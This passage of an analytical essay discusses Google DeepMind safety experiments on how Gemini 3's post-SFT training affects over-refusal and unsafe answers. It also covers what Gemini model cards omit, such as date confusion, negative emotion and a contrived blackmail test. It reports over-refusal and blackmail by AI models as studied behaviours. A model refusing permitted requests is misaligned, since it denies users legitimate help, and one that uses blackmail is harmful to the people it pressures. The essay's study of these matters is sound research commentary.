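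These experiments are also at least one generation removed from the models in Google's technical reports. Google emphasised that it had given reinforcement learning more compute for Gemini 2.5, but neither experiment tested a 2.5 model. Google could have changed the SFT mixture or the rewards before Gemini 3, so the 2026 results can't show whether better SFT examples made 2.5 Flash refuse less than 2.0 Flash. Because the results concern safety and related behaviour, they also give no reason to think that reinforcement learning matters little for mathematics or coding.

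The first experiment is still decent evidence for the narrower claim that Gemini 3's training after SFT makes little net difference to how often it over-refuses or gives unsafe answers on Google's tests. Someone who had read only the 2.5 report, which explains RL*F at length, would probably have expected a larger difference.

### What the posts add to Google's reports

The first post shows that Google can publish a comparison of a model with and without its later training stages while keeping its data and reward private. The second post adds that the choice of teacher can matter as much as the choice of prompts, a point the reports barely mention. Google still hasn't disclosed which teachers it uses for its production models.

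The posts are also franker about Gemini's faults. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro card lists the model's main risks as jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safety training) and possible deterioration in long conversations, and its other known limitations as hallucinations and occasional slowness. It doesn't mention date confusion, blackmail or negative emotion, though the point about long conversations might loosely cover negative emotion. A customer summarising this year's documents would benefit from knowing that the model may doubt the date, though a highly contrived blackmail test may not belong in a short card for customers.

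The findings could soon affect the models that people use. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) says that Google DeepMind's safety team used to avoid working on current priorities for Gemini, partly because such work seemed a poor guide to future risks. The team now works closely with the groups building Gemini and tries to get its changes into production. Shah and Farquhar list both experiments as part of this effort, along with training models on synthetic documents to give them positive traits. If Google changes Gemini's behaviour by replacing SFT responses, the change could be large, and the current wording of its model cards, "different types of instruction tuning data", would still be accurate.
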